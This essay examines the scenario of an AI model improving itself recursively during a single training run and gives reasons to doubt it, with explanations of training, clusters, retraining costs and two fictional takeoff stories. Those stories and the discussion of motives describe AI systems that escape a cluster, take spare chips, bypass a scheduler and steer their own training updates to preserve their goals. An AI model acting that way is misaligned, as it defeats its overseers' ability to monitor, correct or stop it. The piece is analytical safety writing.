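# Recursive self-improvement during training: the scenario and the reasons to doubt it

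## What the scenario claims and how a training run works

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in an AI system that also raises the system's ability to make further improvements. The idea is about sixty years old. In most versions, a finished machine designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. In a narrower version, the self-improvement happens while a single model is still being trained.

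In that version, a company is training a large AI model on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which other projects share. Partway through training, the model becomes good enough at programming and AI research to work on its own design. It finds idle chips and uses them to write and test improved versions of itself. Each version is better than the last at finding improvements, so the gains compound, and the model far surpasses human ability before the engineers next check on the run.

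*Fast takeoff*, or "FOOM", is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks. AI researchers were already using the word "FOOM" in 2008, according to Der Spiegel (2026). The essayist Gwern has written the scenario as a short story. No laboratory has reported such a takeoff, so any judgement of it has to start from what training is and what a model can reach during training.

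### One step of training

The model in the scenario is a neural network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an input into a prediction. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. The numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs are its *weights*. A large model often has hundreds of billions of them, and they store what the network has learned. The weights start out random, and the *training run* is the continuous job, lasting days to months, that makes them useful. The *training code* is the set of human-readable programs that define the network, feed it data and update its weights.

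Each step begins when the training code draws a batch of text and feeds it to the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training code looks up the token that really came next and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the error at that position is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the error is 4.6. The average of these errors over the batch is a single number, L. A procedure named backpropagation then works backwards through the network and finds, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly. Finally the training code shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

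w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that follows a schedule the engineers chose. Production runs use more elaborate rules that keep running averages of earlier slopes, but the basic procedure is the same. After each update, the run moves on to the next batch.

At this stage, the training code uses the network's predictions only to calculate the error. The predictions don't open files or start programs. The rule for changing the weights is also in the training code, outside the network, and it stays the same however good the predictions become.

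Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so training a network of 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a share called the job's *utilisation*. Then 16,000 chips need about 65 days. With 16 million tokens in a batch, the run takes about 940,000 steps of about six seconds each, and no single step changes the model much.

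The weights of such a network fill about 800 gigabytes, more than one ordinary chip can hold, so engineers split the network across a group of chips and use many such groups, each holding a full copy. Each group processes its own share of the batch. The groups then exchange their results, average them and apply the same update, so that all copies stay identical. Because the chips must wait for one another at each step, one broken chip or slow cable can delay thousands of chips.

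Because hardware fails often at this scale, the training code regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights at one moment. Engineers can resume from it after a crash, test it to check the model's progress, or roll the run back to it if the error jumps. A checkpoint is a file, so any program with the right permissions could load it on other chips and run it. Changing that copy doesn't affect the original run unless something loads the altered weights back into it.

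### Pretraining and post-training

The process just described, predicting an enormous body of text, is called *pretraining* and is the first large stage of training. *Post-training* covers the shorter stages that follow, in which developers turn the text predictor into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Some of it applies the same arithmetic to a smaller set of example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own attempts and the training code rewards the good ones.

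In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that has most improved coding and mathematics. The model writes text that leads to an answer, and an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong. The update then makes the model more likely to write text like that which led to correct answers. He stresses that the method suits tasks with checkable answers, and that progress on those tasks need not carry over to the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

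During pretraining the model takes no actions, so anyone who places the takeoff there has to explain how predictions become actions. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model writes code and the training system runs it, normally inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the cluster. The model's behaviour also affects what it learns next, because it is trained on its own attempts. Part of the path from prediction to action therefore already exists in post-training, and the doubt there is whether the model could get out of the sandbox.

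### Three things that "its own code" can mean

Descriptions of the scenario have the model rewriting "its own code", and the phrase can refer to three different objects.

The weights are the closest thing to the model itself, but they are numbers set by training rather than code written by a programmer, and they contain no readable instruction that could be edited to make the model better at algebra. A program can easily overwrite them, but it is hard to know which of several hundred billion numbers to change, and by how much. The only general method in wide use for finding those changes is more training.

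The training code is ordinary software that a capable programmer, human or machine, can read and edit. A better learning rate or a better choice of data takes effect from the next training step. A new network design usually cannot use the old weights unchanged, which is the basis for the objection that a model would have to retrain from the beginning to benefit from its own ideas.

The *scaffold* is the software around a finished model: its prompts, its tools, its memory, and the program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls it the "harness". The survey describes changing the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent can inspect and edit it from outside the network. Such edits take few resources and work immediately, but they don't change the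 model's weights.

Research on self-improving systems covers some of these objects more than others. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists four layers that existing systems modify: the prompt, the memory or store of skills, the weights and the scaffolding code. Self-Refine modifies the prompt, using written criticism of its own drafts. GENOME modifies the weights by applying evolutionary search to a small set of added parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the scaffolding code, the program that directs the agent. The list has no separate layer for training code, though that is what a model would most naturally edit to learn better during its own training run.

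*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model has learned from the choices that govern how it learns. An instruction to run tests before submitting software is an example of what a model has learned. The choices that govern learning include the training objective, the update procedure, and the rule for selecting which corrected attempts go into the next round of training. The process that revises those choices is a third level, and it can also change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on how long a change lasts and what it affects. A correction within one task disappears when the task ends, while an edit to a memory file carries over into later sessions. Only changes to the procedures that produce or approve later updates count as recursive development.

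By that standard, an ordinary training run is not recursive, however much the model improves. The scenario requires the model to gain access to the training code or to some other process that produces better weights.

### How a cluster hands out its chips

It also needs chips to run on. On a shared cluster, a program called the scheduler decides which job runs on which chips. Slurm and Kubernetes are two common ones. A user submits a job with a priority and a request, say 512 chips for twelve hours. The scheduler queues the job until enough chips are free, starts the program on them, and takes the chips back when the job ends or its time runs out. It may also stop a low-priority job to make room for an urgent one. A large training run needs all its chips at once, so it typically holds one big block for weeks while smaller experiments start and finish on the other chips.

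Some idle time is unavoidable, because chips sit empty while the scheduler collects enough of them for a big job, and operators hold some machines in reserve to replace broken ones. *Spare compute* is chip time that no scheduled job is using and another program could use. Low utilisation is different. A chip that reaches 40 per cent of its peak rate during a training run is still busy, mostly moving data or waiting for other chips, so a second program could not simply use the other 60 per cent.

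A model could gain access to the unused chips in two ways. It could submit a job like any other user, which requires an account and a network connection to the scheduler and normally leaves a record. Or it could bypass the scheduler by breaking through the cluster's security. Either way, the amount of chip time matters as much as the access, because most ideas for improving a neural network have to be tested by training one. Economists and AI researchers speak of a *compute bottleneck* when the chips available for experiments limit the speed of research, however able the researcher.

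### From Good's machine to trained networks

The argument predates all of this machinery. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The essay *Technological Singularity* also quotes his forecast that somebody would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

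In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. He also wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The intelligence explosion he described happens over a succession of machines, and his argument doesn't require any of them to change while it is still learning.

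The picture of one program that edits itself came later. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) said the term "seed AI" was his and defined it as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of the available hardware or could quickly create new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology. In this picture the mind is the source code, so an edit to the program changes the intelligence as soon as the program restarts.

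Even then, people in the discussion distinguished between kinds of self-modification. In an exchange that Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set apart self-modification like that of the human brain, where the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed. A neural network in training changes in roughly this way, with a fixed learning rule continually updating its weights.

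*Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, records an older expectation that neural networks "would have a harder time self-improving" than some other designs, because nobody built them for that purpose. The field went on to build neural networks anyway. The scenario of a takeoff during training therefore applies a mechanism conceived for hand-written programs to systems whose abilities are stored in learned numbers. This does not refute the scenario, since a network can write programs, including training code. But it no longer follows automatically that a system that can edit its source becomes smarter at once.

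### Two loops under one name

*Within-run improvement* is self-improvement by a model that is still being trained. The closest clear example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. As the network improved, so did its opponent, which made the games better training material. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the program reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky took this speed as support for his side of the debate about fast takeoff, but he did not count the case as self-improvement. He argued that something resembling FOOM could happen without it. He seems right not to count it, since skill at Go improved the training games but gave the network no ability to alter the learning procedure. Go also has fixed rules that settle who won.

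*Between-generation improvement* is the slower loop, in which finished models help to build their successors and each successor needs its own training run. The most commonly cited example is now Anthropic's model Claude, which the company reports wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists other such contributions, including generating training data and evaluating checkpoints. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research organisation, which may include human researchers, as the thing that improves. Its equations include a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that follows once a successor has been built and tested. Between generations, that delay includes a whole training run, whereas a takeoff within a single run would require it to be only hours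 long.

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI facilitating its own research and development, with a footnote saying that "self" is meant only structurally. LessWrong's *Seed AI* still describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. A single article can use both senses: Der Spiegel cites Anthropic's warning that recursively self-improving systems may arrive before institutions are ready, and in the next paragraph describes algorithms that set their own goals and optimise themselves. Yet according to Chen and colleagues' summary, the end point in Anthropic's essay is agents that design and train successor models. Their own survey puts automated AI research in a separate category, where "Improvement compounds across systems, not within one".

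Because the two loops share a name, people can mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is evidence about the slower loop, but it doesn't show whether a half-trained model could improve the run that is producing it. Likewise, a proof that no network can usefully rewrite itself in mid-training wouldn't show that finished models can't speed up the design of the next ones.

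Some arrangements are borderline. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* also mentions models that steer training runs. If a finished model adjusts the training of another, this is not the scenario, because the weights that improve are the other model's. If engineers instead loaded a checkpoint from a run in progress, gave it tools, and let it edit that run's training code, any gain would reach the model before its training ended. The improvement would then be within-run, even with people watching and every chip properly scheduled.

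## How the scenario is supposed to unfold, and what it assumes

The fullest accounts of a takeoff during training are fiction. The most detailed is Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). Gwern wrote it to help readers imagine a fast takeoff "using solely known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects".

### A search left running overnight

A reviewer wants a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional company, to add error bars to his paper on evolutionary search. This method keeps a population of programs, tests each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. His earlier results varied a lot, and a few runs did strangely well. To get the error bars, he starts another run on a pod of 4,096 chips, expects it to finish by the next afternoon, and goes out for drinks.

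The system, HQU, starts from operations as basic as matrix multiplication and produces programs that play randomised simulated games. Programs that earn more reward survive. The search rediscovers layered neural networks and then gradient descent, the procedure ordinary training uses to update weights. Later it finds a learning rule that changes the weights during an episode of play. HQU copies the final weights of each episode into the next, so an agent keeps what it has learned. Networks that learn continually tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, but Gwern stipulates that large networks no longer have this problem.

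As the agents get better, HQU gives the fitter ones harder tasks, including programming and web navigation, and more computing power, "scavenging spare compute where it can". Then one of the search's choices turns out better than usual, and "the improvements are compounding". Gwern lists possible causes without picking one. HQU may have added a line of code that makes a simple kind of network work, built a deeper network, fixed a fault in how it stores memories, or found a design that humans gave up on thirty years earlier. A defective processor may also have given it more resources than it should have had.

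At three in the morning the model's ability jumps, and nobody is reading the logs. Anyone who was would have noticed little, because the graphs average over so many tasks that a new way of solving one class of them looks like a small bump. The model now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. Some of its training tasks use live websites, and it leaves the cluster before the first day is over.

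The run is also small. In the story, companies must report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, where a petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The threshold is therefore about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute needed to train a 400-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. HQU stays below the threshold, so the researcher needs no ethics approval and no one else has a reason to look at the run.

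In Gwern's story, the model's gains before it leaves come from a search that the researcher started and from a learning rule that the search found. The model does not design any of these upgrades or rewrite its own code, so it is inaccurate to cite the story as an example of a model editing itself during training. The run is still recursive in the strict sense, because the search changes both the weights and the procedure that produces later updates.

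Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* gives a reason to doubt that a company would get this far with such a method, although it discusses analogies with evolution rather than Gwern's story. Pope holds that training one big model is the best way we know to turn a given amount of compute into ability, and that splitting the compute among huge numbers of separate runs wastes it. If one HQU agent can learn to understand the world within a small share of a small run, it is odd that MoogleBook's much larger conventional models haven't done so first. Gwern's partial answer is that unusually large batches made HQU's training more stable and that it also "had a bit of luck".

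### Sable's sixteen hours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional company, Galvanic, has just trained a model named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic has Sable work for a night on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the run uses 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for sixteen hours. Sable produces over a trillion of these lists, which would take a person fourteen thousand years to think if each were worth one English word.

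SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, adds that Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest to gather knowledge and refine its own ways of thinking. It doesn't retrain itself that night. It expects Galvanic to apply gradient descent the next day to the thinking that led to correct answers, so it works in a way that will make the update reinforce the habits it wants to keep. In the morning, the engineers are pleased with the results and run the update.

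So Sable relies on the engineers to change its weights. This is less unusual than it sounds, because reinforcement learning always trains a model on its own attempts. Galvanic has also already given Sable 200,000 chips, so it doesn't need to find idle ones. It only has to use the chips it has for something other than the assigned task.

AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and made Sable more like existing systems. Their version reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and fine-tunes its own weights. They wanted to show that the plot doesn't depend on major breakthroughs in design. But a model that fine-tunes itself needs access to training software and to the file that holds its weights, which the book's Sable didn't need.

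Nobody is watching the AI in Gwern's story, whereas Galvanic monitors Sable but its monitoring fails. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they made the company cautious so that Sable would face a challenge, and that they expect the most reckless real companies to be worse. In a companion page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they concede that a sufficiently paranoid company would see warning signs and shut Sable down. The plot therefore depends on how companies behave as well as on what the model can do.

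Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book "full of examples that don't quite make sense" and premises that it doesn't fully explain. In the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) raises a more specific objection, doubting that a method of control could work one day and fail completely after a sixteen-hour run. The researcher reads the run as a "cherry on top", one extra training step after a vastly larger amount of training, and argues that problems that grow with scale should show up earlier in milder forms. Another participant replies that AI methods that work at small scale often fail at large scale, and that a model can look well behaved under light training and then learn to exploit its reward under heavier training.

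They were arguing about Sable's goals, but the size of the run matters just as much for its ability. Suppose Galvanic had trained Sable on the same 200,000 GPUs for a hundred days. Sixteen more hours would add less than one per cent to the computation. For that to produce a leap in ability, Sable would have to improve far more per hour than it did during those hundred days. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it can, thanks to a way of scaling that nobody has tried before.

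### Five assumptions

Both stories involve a loop in which a model finds an improvement, tests it, adopts it, and then uses its increased ability to look for the next one. This loop can run away within a single training run only if five things are true.

1. The model can change what determines its ability, whether that is its weights, the training code or the data it learns from. If it can't, extra chips let it run more copies or work for longer, but it gets no better at the work. The loop fails at the first improvement.

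2. Enough spare compute is within its reach. Without it, the model can't find out which of its ideas work, so the loop stops at the testing stage.

3. Gains carry over into the same running model. If a better design needs fresh weights, the model has only produced a plan for a successor, and the loop turns into between-generation improvement.

4. The run continues without people noticing or stopping it. An engineer who pauses the job ends the loop at whatever stage it has reached. One who goes back to an earlier checkpoint also removes the gains from that run, although a copy of the improved weights somewhere else would survive.

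5. Each gain makes the next come faster. If this is false, the model improves for a while and then slows down, and in the morning the engineers find a surprisingly good model. Say the first improvement takes eight hours. If every later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into sixteen hours. If every later one takes twice as long, only the first is finished by then.

If one assumption is weak, the scenario depends more on another. If gains don't carry over (assumption 3), the model could still train a replacement overnight, but it would need far more spare compute (assumption 2). If each gain speeds up the next only slightly (assumption 5), the process has to stay hidden for many nights instead of one (assumption 4).

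In neither story does a model meet all five assumptions during training. Gwern's story comes closer. The search can change the learning rule, and the weights persist from one episode to the next, so assumptions 1 and 3 hold by construction, although the search makes the improvements, not the model. The run is a small overnight job, which satisfies assumption 4. The story mentions the spare compute only in a parenthesis and supports the acceleration only with the word "compounding". In the book, Galvanic supplies the compute and carries the gains over in its next update. But Sable doesn't enter a cycle in which each improvement speeds up the next until three years later, when it understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself. The takeoff therefore comes long after training, even though Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, did much to establish the idea of fast takeoff.

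### Whether a model would want to change itself

None of the five assumptions is about motive. HQU doesn't need a motive before it leaves the cluster, because the search keeps the better programs whether or not any of them is trying to improve. But if a model has to look for chips and edit training code, something must lead it to do so. An engineer's instruction could be enough, though in most versions of the scenario the model does it unprompted.

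The standard case for this comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He reasoned that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more ability. He also doubted that counteracting the drive would work for long. In a talk from the same year, recorded in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an AI that feels nauseous whenever it thinks of changing its source code. He suggested that such a system would treat the nausea as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building other programs to carry out the changed computations. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the motive. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It), they write that AIs able to improve themselves "probably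 will", but grant that today's systems understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues the reverse from much the same premises. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts with the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: great ability can serve any goal, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire power and resources, and nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. Salib says these reasons apply equally to an AI thinking about a more capable version of itself. He uses words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that the system behave as if it had such states.

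Salib argues that an AI may not be able to simply copy its goal into a new version, because the goal its programmers wrote down may not be the one it learned. For example, an AI rewarded in training for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained an improved version on the same reward, that version might find that casting clips from molten metal is quicker, and come to value casting. The new version would be better by the programmers' measure, but the original AI would have a stronger rival for its metal. To prevent that, the original would have to locate its real goals among billions of weights and transfer them intact, which researchers can't do either.

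Systems do learn the wrong goal in practice. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The experimenters then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys, half of them useless, before it opened the last chest.

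On this account, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. Three of the six possible orders lead to unlimited self-improvement without a pause, because the AI can already preserve its goals by the time it recognises the danger. In a fourth, it improves itself for a while and stops when it sees the risk. In the other two, it recognises the danger first and waits until it can both improve itself and keep its goals. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest ability to gain and preserving goals the hardest, so he expects a pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

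The argument is weaker against improvements that leave the goals alone. Salib considers two, copying and faster hardware. Exact copies would share the original's goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor. Faster hardware is safer for the AI, though he notes that getting it might mean building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. On a cluster, that difficulty mostly disappears because the chips are already there. More chips would let the model run faster or in more copies, but wouldn't by themselves make it learn better.

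Salib's argument is also hard to apply to a model in training. His AI can keep its goals by leaving itself unchanged, but training code changes a half-trained model's weights every few seconds and may change any goals it has, so declining to modify itself wouldn't protect them. A model that cared about its present goals would have a reason to interfere with its training, but it might only steer or slow the updates, without becoming more capable. Sable does something like this when it shapes the next day's update. Later in the book it considers improving itself but holds back for Salib's reason, because gradient descent would change what it wants and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. A model's concern for its goals therefore makes tampering with a training run more plausible, but makes runaway improvement during the run less plausible.

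A model also doesn't need its own motive to improve itself if people supply one, as engineers would if they gave a checkpoint access to its own training code. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, even though nobody has solved the problem that Salib expects to hold AIs back.

### What a story can establish

A story can show that a chain of events is coherent. In Gwern's story, a takeoff during training takes a routine experiment, a search that rewards whatever works, and graphs that don't show the one change that matters. It doesn't need a programmer to create a self-aware machine on purpose or a guard to fall asleep. AI in Context replaces several speculative parts of the Sable story in its retelling, and the plot still works.

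A story is a weak test even of whether the scenario is coherent, because Gwern can declare that continual learning works without showing how. The text also doesn't make clear how HQU's parts fit together, in particular whether the outermost loop is the evolutionary search or gradient descent, and where one agent ends and the next begins. An engineer who tried to build HQU would have to decide, and might find that no arrangement does everything the story requires.

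A story isn't evidence that its events are likely. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and a tale about Sable where readers would expect evidence. But according to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares call the tale's details speculative illustrations and stand by only the ending, in which humanity loses to a superintelligence. They compare this to playing the chess program Stockfish, where a person can foresee the result without foreseeing the moves. The comparison helps them only if a superintelligence already exists, so it doesn't support the earlier claim that one could arise overnight, during or just after training. The details matter for that claim.

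Every assumption that a scenario needs lowers its probability. If each of the five assumptions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the figure is 3 per cent. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander says he thinks it is hard to multiply the doubts about AI catastrophe in a way that leaves less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome within a decade. But his estimate covers catastrophe by any route, while a takeoff inside one training run is a single route that needs all five assumptions to hold. The probabilities of those assumptions have to be estimated from evidence about networks, clusters and the people who run them.

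## Whether a neural network can rewrite itself while it trains

Two of the five assumptions are about the network. The model must be able to change what determines its ability, and the gains must reach the model already running. The best-known doubts about both come from how neural networks work. Such an objection might show that a takeoff during training is impossible, or only that it would take months instead of a night. Even the weaker result would count against the scenario, which depends on speed, but it wouldn't rule out the slower loop between generations.

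### Unreadable weights and the cost of retraining

A seed AI's source code would be short compared with its store of knowledge, so the AI could study its methods without searching through its facts. But a neural network stores its facts, its skills and whatever procedures it uses for reasoning in the same unreadable weights.

Defenders of the scenario answer that a capable enough model could learn to predict what an edit to its weights would do, much as AI systems learned to predict how proteins fold. It might then write a new skill directly into those weights. Researchers have had some success with small edits. Doubters reply that finding the right edit means running the network on examples and measuring its errors, which ordinary training already does. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but searching for one would probably take many expensive experiments.

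Doubters raise a different objection to edits to the training code, one that became common in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Suppose a model invents a better *architecture*, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations in the network. The old weights suit the old arrangement, so the new network has to start from random weights and go through pretraining again. That takes months on a large cluster, and people would notice. The model that had the idea gains nothing from it, and no model could go through many generations of design in a day.

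The model also can't easily skip testing a change to itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current systems make only shallow changes to themselves because they can't reliably predict whether a deeper change would help.

One answer is that retraining would be needed only once. An AI that designs AI systems better than people do could design a successor that is easy to improve, and the fast loop would start with that successor. That may be so, but the first cycle of improvement would then happen between generations, not within a single training run as the scenario claims. The answer also depends on high intelligence being possible in an easily edited form, and nobody has yet found such a form.

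Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of progress once AI systems do all AI research. Without retraining, Forethought's best guess is that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs must also become half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a far more aggressive case, where a single doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest takeoffs proportionally more.

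This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which AI systems take over AI research at a point when a training run still takes 100 days. In a middling case, the takeoff lasts about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without. If the first run takes 30 days instead, the takeoff with retraining lasts 10 months. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

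The simulation is relevant to a single run because the AI in it continues its own training with ever better algorithms and never starts afresh. It begins with 10^29 FLOP of training. Measured by the FLOP that the original algorithms would have needed, the total reaches only 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days and 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days. Algorithms improve about ten times as fast as they do today, but for weeks the new training adds little to the 100 days of training that came before. Even if every gain reached the running model, the first night would make almost no difference. The simulation can't rule out a faster takeoff, since Forethought chose the rate of progress. But with no retraining at all and the most extreme settings Forethought tried, the takeoff still took more than a month.

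A better reply to the retraining objection is that many improvements leave the architecture alone. Edits to the scaffold take effect immediately. Post-training usually takes far less computing than pretraining. Faster arithmetic or better use of a chip's memory can speed up a run already under way. Forethought left such changes out of the simulation that included retraining, and it grants that large enough gains from them could allow a very fast takeoff. A strong network inside poorly designed software may have a lot of unused ability, which better software could suddenly make usable.

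It is less clear how far such gains can go. Once the software makes good use of the network, further progress needs a better network. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, written self-criticism stops helping within a few rounds, and models often fail to correct an error even after being shown where it is. These findings come from studies from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better.

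The retraining objection therefore shows that redesigning a network is slow, but it doesn't rule out a model improving during training. The objection is weakest against changes that don't require a new network.

### Carrying old weights into a changed network

Engineers can also avoid starting from zero when they change a network's design. Solar Open 2 is a language model with several hundred billion weights, and its developers started it from the weights of its predecessor, which had a different design. Both networks contain *experts*, parallel sub-networks of which only a few process any one token. The old network had 128 experts and the new one has 320. The developers had no way to match them up, so they set the weights of all the new experts randomly and copied selected parts of the rest of the old network. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the network reached an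 average error of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens with the copied weights, compared with 21.5 billion from a fully random start.

That is 1.7 times fewer tokens, but it saves nine billion tokens at the start of a process that often uses trillions. The developers still pretrained the whole network at large scale. They add that, to their knowledge, every other recent large model with a comparable "hybrid" design was trained from scratch. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes larger language models that started from the weights of smaller ones. In preliminary tests the advantage lasted through training, but the report warns that the benefit of such methods typically shrinks, or even becomes a disadvantage, as training continues.

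Other researchers replace one part of a finished network and keep the rest. They most often replace *attention*, the part through which each position in a text draws on the other positions, because the standard kind requires a great deal of computation for long texts. Copying its weights into a kind that requires less computation can work poorly. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026), a study of image networks, the copied attention weights sometimes did worse than random ones, but the layers that process each position separately transferred well. The researchers solved the problem with *distillation*, which trains a new component to reproduce the old one's outputs.

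*Attention Editing* (2026) applies distillation to language models that chat and reason. It gives the new attention random weights and trains it to imitate the original, on the view that carefully mapping old weights to new ones is too restrictive when the two designs differ a lot. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) converts a network piece by piece until nothing of the old design remains. In one example, it replaces the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with layers that read text in sequence. The converted networks keep their performance.

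The least computationally demanding of these methods skips gradient descent. In *ET*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) freeze the old weights and fit only the new ones, using a standard statistical procedure and a small set of unlabelled samples. The converted networks come within 0.25 percentage points of the originals in image-recognition accuracy.

These results show that changing a network's architecture doesn't always wipe out what it has learned. But most of the conversions were meant to produce a network that performs about as well as the old one and needs fewer resources to run. If the new design learns better, the benefit comes from the training that follows. A model that converted itself overnight would have a better starting point, but most of the learning would still be ahead. So far, the quickest conversions have also worked only on small networks.

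### Where better training data would come from

The next objection concerns the model's training data. A large language model gets its general ability from an enormous body of human writing, none of it by anyone much smarter than the smartest people. A bigger or better network would imitate that writing more exactly and might extrapolate a little beyond it. To go much further, it would need a similar quantity of text from smarter writers, and the only source would be the model itself. Researchers have often observed that training on smaller sets of examples tends to bring out abilities a model already has or add narrow ones, though nobody has established this as a law.

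Writing that much text takes a lot of compute. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so the network of 400 billion weights described earlier would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to produce 15 trillion new tokens. That is a third of the compute used in the original run, and it doesn't include training on the new tokens. This figure would be higher if the model had to generate long reasoning before each text, or if most of its drafts were discarded.

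In one version of the argument, the problem gets worse with each generation. Suppose that a model k times as capable needs k times as many weights. Under the usual scaling rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, it should train on k times as much text. Each token also takes k times as much computation to produce, because the network is k times as large, so the total computation grows by a factor of k². If the available computing power grows only k-fold between generations, each generation takes k times as long as the one before. With k = 2, the waiting times run 1, 2, 4, 8, and progress slows as the models get better.

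The argument's first step is weak because nobody knows how many weights a given level of intelligence needs. The scaling rule also describes today's learning algorithms, and much better ones may exist, since people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads. A model good at AI research might find one. Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument shows only that the process slows down, not that it can't start.

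A stricter result applies to a model that learns only from its own writing. Suppose the model gives each possible text x a probability p(x), and we train a new model, q, on unlimited samples from it. Training minimizes the average of −log q(x), which is smallest when q equals p, so the new model is a copy of the old one. With a limited number of samples, some rare texts never turn up, and the copy gives them too little probability. After many rounds the rare cases disappear, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* points out that this would happen even to a model that understood itself perfectly.

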